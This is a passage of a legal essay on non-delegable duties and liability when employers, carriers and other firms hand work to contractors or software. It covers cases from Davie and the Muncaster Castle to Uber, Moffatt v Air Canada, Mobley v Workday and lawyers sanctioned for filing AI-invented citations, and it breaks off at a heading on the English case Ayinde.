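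The driver has the better argument if the developer sets the program up for the warehouse and keeps running it, because the developer is then doing planning that managers used to do. An off-the-shelf program that the warehouse's own managers configure is more like a tool. But if those managers should have noticed the short breaks, the driver can rely on the employer's own careless supervision, whichever comparison fits.

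### What the 1969 Act requires

Parliament responded to *Davie* with the *Employer's Liability (Defective Equipment) Act 1969*, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland. The Act was meant to help employees who could not recover damages from the manufacturer, for example because it was insolvent or they could no longer trace it.

The employee must prove that they suffered a personal injury in the course of employment because of a defect in equipment, that the employer provided the equipment for the purposes of its business, and that the defect was wholly or partly the fault of a third party. The court must then treat the injury as the result of the employer's negligence as well, however careful the employer was. Personal injury includes disease and mental impairment, so the Act covers more than sudden accidents.

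The employee does not have to identify the third party but must still show that somebody was at fault, through negligence, breach of statutory duty or another wrong that creates liability in tort. Any agreement that excludes or limits the employer's liability under the Act is void. The employer can argue that the employee was partly to blame and can seek a contribution towards the damages from the person at fault. The Act protects only people who work under a contract of service or apprenticeship, so it does not cover self-employed platform drivers.

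### Is scheduling software "equipment"?

The Act's definition "includes any plant and machinery, vehicle, aircraft and clothing". The House of Lords interpreted it broadly in two cases.

*Coltman v Bibby Tankers* (1988) concerned the *Derbyshire*, a 90,000-ton ship that sank, allegedly because its design made it unseaworthy. The House of Lords unanimously held that a ship was equipment, overturning a majority decision of the Court of Appeal. Lord Oliver said "equipment" covered "every article of whatever kind furnished by the employer" for the purposes of the business. He rejected the argument that the employer must have handed the item to the employee, as it would a hand tool.

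In *Knowles v Liverpool City Council* (1993), a labourer was moving a flagstone into the shovel of a digger when a corner broke off and the stone injured his finger. The manufacturer had not cured the flagstone properly. A flagstone is a material, not a tool, but Lord Jauncey held that it was equipment because the council used it in its business of repairing pavements. He saw no sensible difference between a spanner that snaps in a worker's hand and a bolt that shears while the worker is tightening it with a sound spanner.

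*Chuhan* shows a limit to this approach. In November 2018, when a solicitor at the law firm Dechert pulled open a fire door at the office café, the top of the handle came off and hit her head. The judge dismissed her claim because an ordinary office door is part of the building, and the Act does not cover the premises themselves. He gave some weight to how directly an item contributes to the employer's business, and contrasted the door with legal textbooks, a computer or a telephone. The county court's decision does not bind other courts, but much of its reasoning follows what the House of Lords said in *Coltman*.

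The contrast helps the forklift driver, because a rostering program contributes to a warehouse's business far more directly than a café door contributes to a law firm's. But Lord Oliver spoke of articles and chattels, which are movable physical things, and a program on a developer's servers is not clearly either. A court could avoid this problem if the code runs inside a scanner, a conveyor or a robot, since an error in the code would make the machine itself defective. It would have to extend Lord Oliver's words to cover a roster that reaches the driver as a message on his own phone.

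Lord Oliver said that Parliament wanted the Act to make employers liable for "defective plant of every sort with which the employee is compelled to work". On that reasoning, hosted software ought to count as plant, because an employee has to follow a roster wherever the software is running. No court appears to have decided the point.

The employee must also prove a defect and a third party's fault. The programming mistake in the driver's case is a defect, and a careless design can be one too. But if a pacing program sets exhausting targets because the warehouse asked for them, the program is working as intended. The employee can then sue the employer for its own unsafe system of work, without using the Act.

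Proof can be difficult even with a simple object. The solicitor in *Chuhan* would probably have lost even if the door had been equipment. The threads of the screw that held the handle were damaged, but the judge thought workmen had probably caused the damage when they refitted it after the accident. Software that the developer updates every week creates the same problem, so employers need the kind of version records that Mello recommended to hospitals.

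### Criminal duties and contractors

Safety statutes also impose duties on employers, which public authorities enforce by prosecution. Since the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013, a breach of most British safety regulations no longer gives an injured worker a claim for damages by itself, so a worker who sues must usually prove negligence. But an employer cannot avoid prosecution just by showing that a contractor was doing the work.

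The main British authority is *R v Associated Octel* (1996), which The Independent's *Employer guilty over injury to contractor* (1996) summarises. Octel ran a chemical plant and had hired a specialist firm to repair a tank lining. One of the firm's workers was cleaning the lining with acetone from an old paint bucket when his light bulb broke and ignited the vapour. The flash fire burned him badly.

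Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires an employer to run its business (its "undertaking") so that people it does not employ are not exposed to risks, so far as is reasonably practicable. Courts decide what is reasonably practicable by weighing what the employer could have done against the risk and the cost. Octel argued that the work was not part of its undertaking because it had no right to control how the contractor did it. A judge had accepted a similar argument two years earlier in *RMC Roadstone Products Ltd v Jester*, holding that work a company leaves entirely to a contractor is the contractor's undertaking.

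Lord Hoffmann replied that Octel had confused vicarious liability with a duty that the Act places on the employer itself. Running a chemical plant includes getting its tanks repaired, so Octel had to insist on whatever reasonably practicable conditions would make the repair safe. Octel's system required its engineers to consider the precautions for each job before authorising it, but the prosecution produced evidence that they did so perfunctorily. They had given the worker protective clothing and a mask, but not a special lamp or a closed container for the acetone.

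A warehouse that uses a program to direct agency staff is running its own undertaking in the same sense. *Octel* suggests that having managers sign off the program's rosters would be a poor defence if they approved them without checking them.

Section 14 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act expressly provides that nobody can transfer a duty to another person. The federal government, both territories and every state except Victoria have adopted the Act. Under section 16, several people can have the same duty at once, and each must perform it to the extent that they can influence and control the matter. An agreement that purports to take away somebody's control does not reduce their duty, so an employer cannot reduce its duty by signing a contract that forbids it to change the developer's settings. New South Wales has added a specific duty for digital work systems.

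### Control and due diligence in Canada

Octel lost its argument about control, but control can still matter when a court asks whether an employer did enough. In *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2023), judges of the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed about where control belongs in the legal analysis. The city had hired a company, Interpaving, to repair a water main and take charge of safety on the site. In September 2016, an Interpaving employee reversed a road grader through an intersection and killed a pedestrian. The site had neither the fence nor the signaller that regulations required. Interpaving pleaded guilty. The Ontario government also prosecuted the city as an employer, because the city had hired Interpaving and sent its own inspectors to check the quality of the work.

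The eight judges who decided the case split evenly, so the Ontario Court of Appeal's ruling against the city stood. Justice Martin, writing for four of them, said the prosecutor did not have to prove that the city controlled the workers or the site. The legislature had defined an employer without mentioning control, and wanted several organisations to be responsible for the same precautions so that one might catch what another missed. She thought a control requirement would turn prosecutions into finger-pointing. Control mattered only when the employer tried to prove due diligence, meaning that it had taken every reasonable precaution.

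Three of the other judges, in reasons by Justices Rowe and O'Bonsawin, would have applied a safety measure to an employer only if it related to work that the employer controlled and performed through its workers. They said that making other employers responsible adds "illusory braces", because holding a company liable for a precaution it cannot carry out protects nobody. This is a serious objection to holding a company liable for a distant contractor, but it is weaker for a warehouse that chose its pacing program and can change the targets or switch it off.

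Justice Martin listed four considerations for due diligence: how much control the employer had, whether it delegated control because it lacked the necessary skill, whether it checked the contractor's ability to follow the safety rules, and whether it monitored the work effectively. In *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2024), the Ontario Superior Court of Justice applied them and upheld the city's acquittal. The city had used Interpaving on about 40 projects in five years, had paid extra for expertise it lacked, and had passed on complaints and concerns about traffic, fencing and signs. The Safety Mag's *Sudbury case comes to 'the end of the road'* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal refused to hear a further appeal in March 2025.

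The city therefore had a duty that it could not contract out of, but it escaped conviction because it had chosen its contractor sensibly and monitored the work. By the same reasoning, the deployer of a rostering or pacing program would have to check the program and monitor it through injury and fatigue reports, much as a hospital should check and monitor its clinical software. A deployer would find it harder than the city did to rely on its monitoring as a defence. The city had handed daily management of the site to another company, whereas a warehouse that buys a program usually still manages the workers who follow the program's instructions.

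The result may differ across Canada because the definition of an employer varies by province, as MLT Aikins' *SCC rules owner can be employer of 3rd-party employees under OHS law* notes.

### Why American injury suits rarely test the point

In the United States, an injured employee usually cannot sue the employer for negligence. In exchange, state workers' compensation schemes pay medical costs and part of lost wages regardless of fault. Most states allow some lawsuits over deliberate harm, and Texas lets private employers opt out of workers' compensation.

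English and Australian workers could still sue their employers, and many did. In 1960, *Some Aspects of the Employee's Common Law Remedy* quoted an English judge who had called *Wilsons* "perhaps the most quoted case in the courts today". American railway workers also kept the right to sue, under a federal statute of 1908. In *Sinkler v Missouri Pacific Railroad* (1958), the US Supreme Court held a railway liable to an employee for the carelessness of a separate company's switching crew. Other American workers can rarely bring such a case.

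Injured workers can still sue outsiders, including the maker of a machine, so a worker hurt by a defective pacing program would be more likely to sue its developer than the warehouse. The warehouse would answer to regulators instead. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and federal inspectors have enforced that duty against warehouse operators. On sites with several employers, inspectors can penalise the company that created a hazard, the one whose employees faced it and the one in overall control of the site. These penalties go to the government, so an injured worker still depends on workers' compensation or a claim against an outsider.

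## Is a carrier liable when it relies on contractors, autopilots or dispatch software?

Workers' compensation bars most injured American employees from suing their employers, but it doesn't bar passengers or cargo owners from suing a carrier, a business that transports people or goods. Carriers have long relied on repair yards, mechanics and hired drivers, and some adopted automation early. The clearest rules on which duties they can hand off come from the law on carrying goods by sea.

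### The repair yard's loose nuts

At common law, a carrier guaranteed that its ship was seaworthy, so having taken care was no defence if it was not. In 1924 an international convention, the Hague Rules, replaced the guarantee with a duty to exercise due diligence, before and at the beginning of the voyage, to make the ship seaworthy and to crew and equip it properly. More than 95 states have ratified the Rules or an amended version, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Alize 1954 v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG* (2021). A ship is normally unseaworthy if a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have fixed it before sailing. If unseaworthiness damaged the cargo, the carrier must prove that it exercised due diligence.

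A carrier does not exercise "due diligence" merely by choosing a good repair yard, though that could satisfy an ordinary duty of care. The House of Lords established this in the *Muncaster Castle*, a case known by the name of the ship. The case was reported in 1961, but the judges ruled in December 1960, as the marine insurer Gard notes in *The Court of Appeal re-affirms the law on exercise of due diligence* (2009). The award was £974, plus interest and costs.

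According to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime case summaries, the ship loaded cargo in Sydney in 1953 and arrived in London with seawater in a hold. Before the voyage, its owners had hired a reputable yard to open some valve covers for a survey. A fitter there did not tighten the nuts properly when he closed the covers, and rough seas worked them loose. Nobody else had been careless. Nobody could have seen the mistake or found it by tapping the nuts with a spanner, and ordinary good practice did not require anyone to watch a skilled fitter do such a simple job.

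Two lower courts decided for the owners, but the House of Lords held them liable. The judges relied on older English and American cases, which had required due diligence in the work itself because owners could otherwise avoid responsibility by hiring reputable agents. They also saw no workable way to decide, case by case, which contractors an owner should answer for. Lord Radcliffe admitted that the wording of the Rules did not fit either side's argument neatly. He concluded that "it is the work itself that delimits the area of the obligation", so a carrier must answer for anything done badly in making the ship seaworthy.

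That is effectively a non-delegable duty, though it is not called one. In *Wilsons and Clyde Coal*, a case about an employer's duty to its workers, the House of Lords had already used the shipowner's duty as an example of one that a person cannot perform just by appointing a competent expert.

Lord Radcliffe said that a carrier's responsibility begins when the ship comes into its "orbit". From then on the carrier must inspect the ship skilfully and repair any fault it could reasonably discover. It is not liable for a shipbuilder's hidden bad workmanship, because the builder was not working for the carrier on a ship the carrier already had. If it were, it might also have to answer for every subcontractor who had supplied the builder. Lord Keith added that an owner who helped to design the ship or supervised its construction might be liable for its own carelessness at that stage.

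This distinction helps with the puzzle that *Davie* left for employers. The maker of the defective drift resembles the shipbuilder, and the tug master in *McDermid* resembles the repair yard. By the same reasoning, a court might treat a hidden mistake in a finished program that a carrier buys like a fault in a newly built ship. It might treat a careless update that the developer installs while the carrier is using the program more like the fitter's loose nuts.

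### The missing warning on the chart

In May 2011 the container ship *CMA CGM Libra* left Xiamen, China, for Hong Kong and ran aground on a shoal. A notice on board warned that the water in and around the port was shallower in many places than the chart showed. The crew had not copied this warning onto the chart or into the passage plan, the route plan that officers prepare before sailing. The master left the marked channel, and the trial judge thought he would probably have stayed in it if he had seen the warning on the chart.

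Salvage cost about $9.5 million. Under a maritime rule called general average, everyone whose property is saved must share the cost, but a shipowner cannot collect from the others if its own breach of contract caused the danger. About 8% of the cargo owners refused to pay and blamed the defective plan.

The shipowners replied that navigation was the master's job. They had hired a competent master, supplied the charts and notices, and had a safety management system that the cargo owners' expert did not criticise. They also relied on a clause in the Hague Rules that exempts a carrier from liability for the crew's navigational mistakes.

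All five judges of the UK Supreme Court decided against the shipowners. Lord Hamblen accepted that preparing a passage plan is a matter of navigation, but held that the exemption does not apply when the mistake has made the ship unseaworthy before it sails. The carrier was responsible for its officers' carelessness even though they had used their own professional judgement, just as carriers are responsible for repair yards and engineers, who also use specialist skill. The shipowners had objected to the label "non-delegable duty", but he thought it a useful summary of what the *Muncaster Castle* had decided.

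The result depends heavily on when the mistake was made. If the officers had planned the route properly but steered badly during the voyage, the carrier could normally have relied on the exemption, unless bad systems or an incompetent crew had caused the mistake.

Suppose a program draws up the plan and leaves out a known danger. International guidelines say the master should approve the plan before departure, so the cargo owners could win by showing that a careful master would have noticed the omission, without having to trace the developer's mistake.

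Automation during the voyage could leave the carrier worse off than a human crew would. The navigation exemption covers the acts and neglect of the master, the crew, the pilot and the carrier's servants, and does not mention machines. If a program steered the ship onto a shoal without any human mistake, the carrier might have to rely instead on a general exemption, which requires it to prove that neither it nor its agents were at fault.

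### Passengers, brakes and mechanics

American courts hold common carriers to a higher standard than ordinary reasonable care. A common carrier is a business that offers to transport any member of the public who pays, such as a railway, an airline or a taxi company. California's Civil Code requires carriers to use "utmost care and diligence" to transport passengers safely, as Advocate Magazine's *Liability in TNC (Uber/Lyft) sexual-assault cases* explains.

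This standard determines how much care a passenger can expect, but not, by itself, whether the carrier is liable for a contractor who fails to take that care. For international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 largely settles that question. The airline is liable up to a fixed sum for death or injury in an accident on board, even if nobody was careless. To avoid liability above that sum, it must prove that neither it nor its servants or agents were negligent, or that a third party alone was to blame.

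A Californian rule about brakes applies to both road carriers and private motorists. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the Supreme Court of California considered a collision that happened when a woman's brakes failed without warning. A mechanic had overhauled them three months earlier and fitted a hose so that it rubbed against a wheel until it burst. He had also repaired the car after another collision two weeks before the accident, but had not worked on the brakes then. Only a mechanic could have noticed the fault, so the court accepted that the driver had not been negligent.

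The other motorist asked the court to make drivers strictly liable for defective brakes. It refused, because most accidents have several causes and strict liability would not settle who should pay whom. If a car's brakes and its brake lights both fail, for example, the driver behind may also be partly to blame. The court thought only the legislature could work out a scheme that did.

The court nevertheless held the driver liable, because her duty to take reasonable care of her brakes was non-delegable and her mechanic had been careless. It reasoned that a non-delegable duty improves the victim's chance of collecting damages from somebody, which reduces the need for strict liability.

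The Supreme Court of California (1968) set a limit in a companion case about a badly soldered brake line. The evidence did not show who had done the soldering or when. The court ruled that the owner would not have breached his duty if he could prove that the fault existed before he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection would not have revealed it. The shipowner and the motorist are therefore in much the same position, since both answer for the people who work on their vehicle but not for a hidden fault that was there when they got it.

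### Who keeps the lookout when a machine steers?

*Brouse v. United States* (1949), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, is an early ruling on automated transport. In July 1947 an army fighter collided with a small private plane over Wauseon, Ohio, killing both people in the private plane. The fighter was crossing an established airway at 220 miles an hour under what the judge called "robot control". Its pilot testified that he had looked in every direction at 15-second intervals. He never saw the other plane and did not know he had hit it until he returned to base.

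The judge held the government liable. He said that the people in charge of a plane under robot control could not avoid the duty to keep "a proper and constant lookout", and that a proper lookout would have prevented the collision. He mentioned no fault in the autopilot, so he did not have to decide who is liable for a machine's mistake. The case was an ordinary negligence claim, and the government was not acting as a carrier. But the ruling fits the later cases on shipping and brakes, since the pilot still had to keep a lookout while the autopilot flew the plane.

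In *Benavides v Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami found a driver two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida. The driver had switched on Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system and was reaching for his dropped phone when the car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman standing beside it and badly injuring her boyfriend. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The claims against Tesla were for defective design and failure to warn, so it was liable as the maker of a product, not for breaching a carrier's duty.

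A robotaxi has no driver to keep a lookout. An injured passenger could argue that the operator is a common carrier and is liable for what its engineers, remote staff and maintenance contractors do, but would still have to show that one of them had been careless. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, by contrast, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

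### Is Uber a common carrier?

Uber uses software to match passengers with drivers whom it classes as independent contractors. More than 3,000 passengers have brought claims in federal court over sexual assaults or harassment by drivers. Judge Charles Breyer manages the cases together, and his *Pretrial Order No. 17* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarises the allegations. The passengers said that Uber's app chooses the driver, route and price, and that Uber tracks each car by GPS and could intervene during a ride. They sued on grounds including Uber's own negligence, a defective app, vicarious liability and a common carrier's non-delegable duty.

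On 10 April 2026, in a case under North Carolina law, Judge Breyer ruled that Uber was a common carrier and owed the passenger a non-delegable duty to transport her safely, as Varona (2026) reports in *Uber Had 'Non-Delegable Duty,' Judge Finds In Assault MDL*. He rejected Uber's argument that it does not carry passengers but connects them with people who do. Gazetteer SF reported from the hearing that the passengers' lawyer had emphasised Uber's control, saying that it selects the driver, controls the ride and controls its communications with both people in the car.

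The ruling is a trial judge's view of one state's law. Breyer had also let common-carrier claims proceed under California law in 2024, but Uber did not dispute at the time that it was a common carrier. Advocate Magazine reports that his reasoning conflicted with that of a California state judge handling similar cases.

### What the juries decided

Uber won the first trial, in a California state court in 2025. The jury found that the company had been negligent about safety but that its negligence was not a substantial factor in causing the passenger's harm.

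The first federal jury verdict came in *Dean v Uber*, decided in Phoenix in February 2026. A 19-year-old woman said her driver had raped her in 2023. The jury awarded her $8.5 million because it found that the driver was Uber's apparent agent. Apparent agency also makes some American hospitals liable for contract doctors. One of her lawyers told the Associated Press that Uber spends billions to make passengers feel they are riding with Uber (Fortune, 2026).

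The evidence in *Dean* included a score from Uber's safety-risk algorithm, which had rated the trip 0.81 on a scale up to 1, indicating an elevated risk (JURIST, *Uber ordered to pay $8.5 million in bellwether sexual assault case*, 2026). The score could support a claim in ordinary negligence because it suggests that Uber could have known this trip was riskier than most. The jury still found that Uber had not been negligent and that its systems were not defective, and it awarded no punitive damages. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so *Dean* does not settle how much care a company must take once its software has flagged a danger.

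The passenger in the next federal case avoided that question. She said her driver had grabbed her leg during a trip in North Carolina in 2019. Before trial she dropped her claims of negligence and defective design and her request for punitive damages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Assault Plaintiff Drops Negligence Claim in Second Trial* (2026). That left the common-carrier claim. After Breyer's ruling, Uber's liability depended on what the driver had done, regardless of its precautions or any risk score. On 20 April 2026 the jury found that the driver had committed battery and awarded her $5,000 (Law360, 2026).

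With a non-delegable duty, the woman in North Carolina did not have to prove that Uber had done anything wrong, but she gave up the claims that might have led a jury to examine how Uber managed the risk. Uber said it would appeal both federal verdicts. It settled a third case, brought by a woman from Texas, just before opening statements, as Consumer Notice's *Uber Sexual Assault Lawsuit Reaches Settlement Ahead of Trial* (2026) reported on 6 October.

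Uber has also been held liable for a driver's carelessness. In August 2023 a driver stopped at the edge of a California motorway after a passenger began vomiting in his car. The passenger's friend, who was 23 and drunk, wandered into traffic and was struck and killed. *Uber ordered to pay $40 million after stranded passenger killed on highway* (Sumagaysay, 2026) reports that the arbitrator, a retired judge, held Uber vicariously liable for the driver and awarded the dead woman's parents $20 million each. Uber had relied on Proposition 22, which California voters passed in 2020 and which classes such drivers as independent contractors. The arbitrator replied that the main materials given to voters had not mentioned the companies' liability. An arbitration award does not bind courts in other cases.

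### When a careful choice of contractor is a defence

People outside the vehicle usually have a weaker claim than its passengers. In *DeRose for Estate of DeRose v. DoorDash, Inc* (JD Supra), a pedestrian's parents sued the delivery company after one of its drivers struck and killed their child. They accepted that the driver was an independent contractor but argued that DoorDash had a non-delegable duty because delivering food through an app was inherently dangerous. A federal court in North Carolina rejected this argument and dismissed the claim in 2023, although the same state's law gave a passenger a claim against Uber for a driver's wrong.

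The carrier in each row below chose its contractor or crew carefully. The last column says whether that is enough to defeat the claim.

| Who was careless | Where the rule applies | Is a careful choice enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Yard repairing the ship before the voyage | Hague Rules, in English law | No |
| Officers planning the route before departure | Hague Rules, in English law | No |
| Officers steering during the voyage | Hague Rules, in English law | Usually, if the carrier's systems were also sound |
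| Builder, before the carrier had the ship | Hague Rules, in English law | Yes, if a skilled inspection would have missed the fault |
| Mechanic working on the brakes | California | No |
| Driver who assaults a passenger | North Carolina, one trial judge's ruling | No |
| Courier who hits a pedestrian | North Carolina, one trial judge's ruling | Yes |

The carrier has no defence where the careless person was doing work that the carrier owed to the claimant, such as preparing the ship for the cargo or driving the passenger home. The rule on brakes also protects strangers, because badly maintained brakes can kill anyone on the road. Choosing a contractor carefully is enough to avoid liability where the carrier had not yet taken charge of the ship, or had undertaken nothing towards the person who was hurt. The exemption for steering a ship fits neither explanation and remains because it is in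 the Hague Rules.

Choosing which driver collects a passenger is part of the journey that a common carrier undertakes to provide, so the carrier cannot hand off its duty of care for that choice to dispatch software. A small taxi firm that buys a finished dispatch program might still argue that a hidden fault in it is like one left by a shipbuilder. Uber would find that argument difficult because it develops the software it uses, and a careless engineer would usually be its employee.

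## What have courts decided when the work was given to software?

In the Uber cases, software chose the driver, but the driver committed the assault. In other cases, software did the disputed work itself. An airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice, a screening program allegedly turned down job applicants, and lawyers cited precedents that software had made up. None of these other cases concerned a physical injury, but in each the judge had to decide whether someone was responsible for work that software had done.

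### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. A chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights there and back and applied for the discount within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

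*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small claim in British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which applies when someone loses money by reasonably relying on a careless false statement. He held that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers, not the airline, described this as treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and he called the argument remarkable. He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. California has since barred a similar defence by statute.

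Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if an employee had carelessly given the advice, because the airline would normally have been vicariously liable for the employee's mistake. It was asking for more protection than it would have had if the advice had come from a call centre.

The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

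Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he did not identify a careless employee or developer. Air Canada did not tell him what kind of program the chatbot was, and the law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it is unclear whether it used AI at all. The decision therefore leaves open whether a company would be liable if it proved that it had tested its chatbot thoroughly, or that a well-chosen contractor had made the mistake. Rivers did not need to rely on a non-delegable duty, because he treated the chatbot's answers as the airline's own statements rather than a delegate's.

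The tribunal's decisions do not bind any court. Five days after this decision, the legal academic Hedley (2024) described it in a post to a mailing list of fellow specialists, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, as "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. Neither side had a lawyer, and Air Canada relied on contract terms it never produced. A court might well reach the same result, but it would have to explain more carefully how the airline had been careless.

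### Who is liable for a rejected job application?

*Mobley v Workday* is a much larger case, and the defendant is the developer, not the deployer. Workday supplies software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software from 2017 and every employer turned him down. One of the jobs was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m.

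Mobley sued Workday under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday replied that these laws apply to employers and that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the main part of the claim proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeal courts elsewhere in the United States had held that a company becomes an agent when an employer gives it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as hiring or firing. Mobley alleged that Workday's software rejected some candidates and recommended others, which is part of hiring.

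Lin held that it made no difference that AI did this work. She found nothing in the laws or the cases that distinguishes "delegating functions to an automated agent versus a live human one". In an earlier case, a company that ran a pension scheme calculated benefits from mortality tables that gave men higher payments. The appeal court considered what the employer had delegated to the company, not how the company calculated the benefits. If the method mattered, Lin reasoned, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

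She also explained which software suppliers are not agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's supplier has not taken part in the decision. Neither has the email provider that delivers the rejections. Workday was different because its tools allegedly helped decide who was rejected.

That distinction would help the forklift driver argue that the developer of the rostering program did more than sell his employer a tool. But Lin was interpreting the word "agent" in discrimination statutes, and a court hearing a negligence claim would not have to follow her.

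### The employer's liability and the developer's

Lin wrote that employers cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating functions like hiring, citing a 1978 US Supreme Court decision. This is close to the principle behind non-delegable duties, but she did not have to decide the point because Mobley had not sued any of the employers. Her ruling concerns the liability of the delegate, Workday, and leaves open what an employer would have to prove if a rejected applicant sued it over Workday's software.

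The judge used an example to show why the developer's liability matters. A developer sells a tool that it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it do not know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an applicant could sue an employer for intentional discrimination only if the employer knew what was happening, so if the developer were not liable either, nobody would be.

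A non-delegable duty would close that gap by making the employer liable, as the diocese was in *AA*. Lin instead closed it by making the developer liable. The victim can then recover damages from the party that did wrong, but an employer unaware of the discrimination can still defend itself against a claim that it discriminated intentionally.

The 2024 ruling came at an early stage, when a judge must assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so Lin did not decide whether Workday's software had discriminated against anybody. She dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally, because knowing that a practice has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers. She let his claim of disparate impact proceed. Such a claim concerns a practice that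 puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage, whether or not anybody intended it.

### Workday's latest stage

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* records that Mobley and four others told her Workday's system had led to their rejection from hundreds of jobs, almost always without an interview. More than 15,000 people have joined.

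Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees but not job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeal courts had taken that view, but Lin rejected it in 2026, HR Dive reports. She later refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Some press coverage made her rulings sound more decisive than they were. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that Lin's order of 6 March 2026 had changed very little.

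In June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday had argued its liability depended on its customers' liability. Lin disagreed, relying on a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court to hold that an agent is directly liable for what it does itself on an employer's behalf. On that view, a developer can be liable even if its customers are not. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in California, applicants who live elsewhere may also be able to rely on the state's law.

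Lin also ruled that lawyer-client confidentiality protects Workday's bias-test data, so the applicants cannot see it, Law360 reports. If courts take the same view in injury cases, a claimant may be unable to find out what a developer's safety tests showed, at least where lawyers were involved in the testing.

The dispute is now about whether the applicants can sue as a group. They have asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. On 10 November 2026, Workday filed its opposition and asked the court to break up the group that had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent.

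Workday's other arguments concern proof. The applicants object to three features, which compare a CV with the job posting, measure how well an application matches the vacancy, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two different companies built the features, they were trained on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. The applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

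Lin has not ruled on these arguments, and the hearing is due on 9 March 2027. The comparison between employers could damage the applicants' case if it holds up, because it suggests that something other than the AI caused the rejections. But it is weaker than it looks, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, and the issue is whether the rejection rate differs by age, race, sex or disability. Workday says the data the applicants obtained contain no ages.

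### Invented citations and the lawyer who signs

Judges have most clearly described a duty as "nondelegable" in cases about lawyers who used AI. Language models can write convincing citations of cases that do not exist, and some lawyers have filed them in court without checking. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document filed in an American federal court certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a proper basis.

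In *Pavelic & LeFlore v Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), which did not involve software, a trial judge had penalised a law firm because one of its partners signed court papers without properly investigating a claim. The US Supreme Court held that the rule, as it then stood, allowed a penalty only against the lawyer who had signed, because his responsibility was personal and nondelegable and could not be shared with his firm. A 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible except in exceptional circumstances.

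*Wadsworth v Walmart* (2025) applied the rule to AI. Lawyers from the firm Morgan & Morgan were suing Walmart and an electric bike maker over an allegedly defective product. One of them, Rudwin Ayala, drafted a motion on what evidence the jury should hear. He asked the firm's AI platform to add Wyoming federal cases on the requirements for such motions, according to Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks these rulings. Eight of the nine cases in the motion appeared to be fake. The filing carried the electronic signatures of two colleagues, Morgan and Goody, who had neither drafted nor reviewed it, according to the column *Office of Bar Counsel*.

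Judge Kelly Rankin of the federal court in Wyoming found that all three lawyers had broken Rule 11, LawNext (2025) reported. He fined Ayala $3,000 and withdrew his permission to appear in the case as an out-of-state lawyer, and he fined the other two $1,000 each, the law firm Ropes & Gray reports. According to Legal AI Governance, Rankin did not accept that a supervising lawyer bore no responsibility because somebody junior had prepared the document. He said that "blind reliance on another attorney" can be an improper delegation of the duty. Midpage's summary of the case, *Wadsworth v. Walmart Inc* (2025), lists *Pavelic* among the key authorities.

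Morgan and Goody's position is more relevant to delegation. They had not used the AI tool and did not know that Ayala, the colleague they relied on, had used it. The judge held them responsible because they had signed.

### The English case: *Ayinde*

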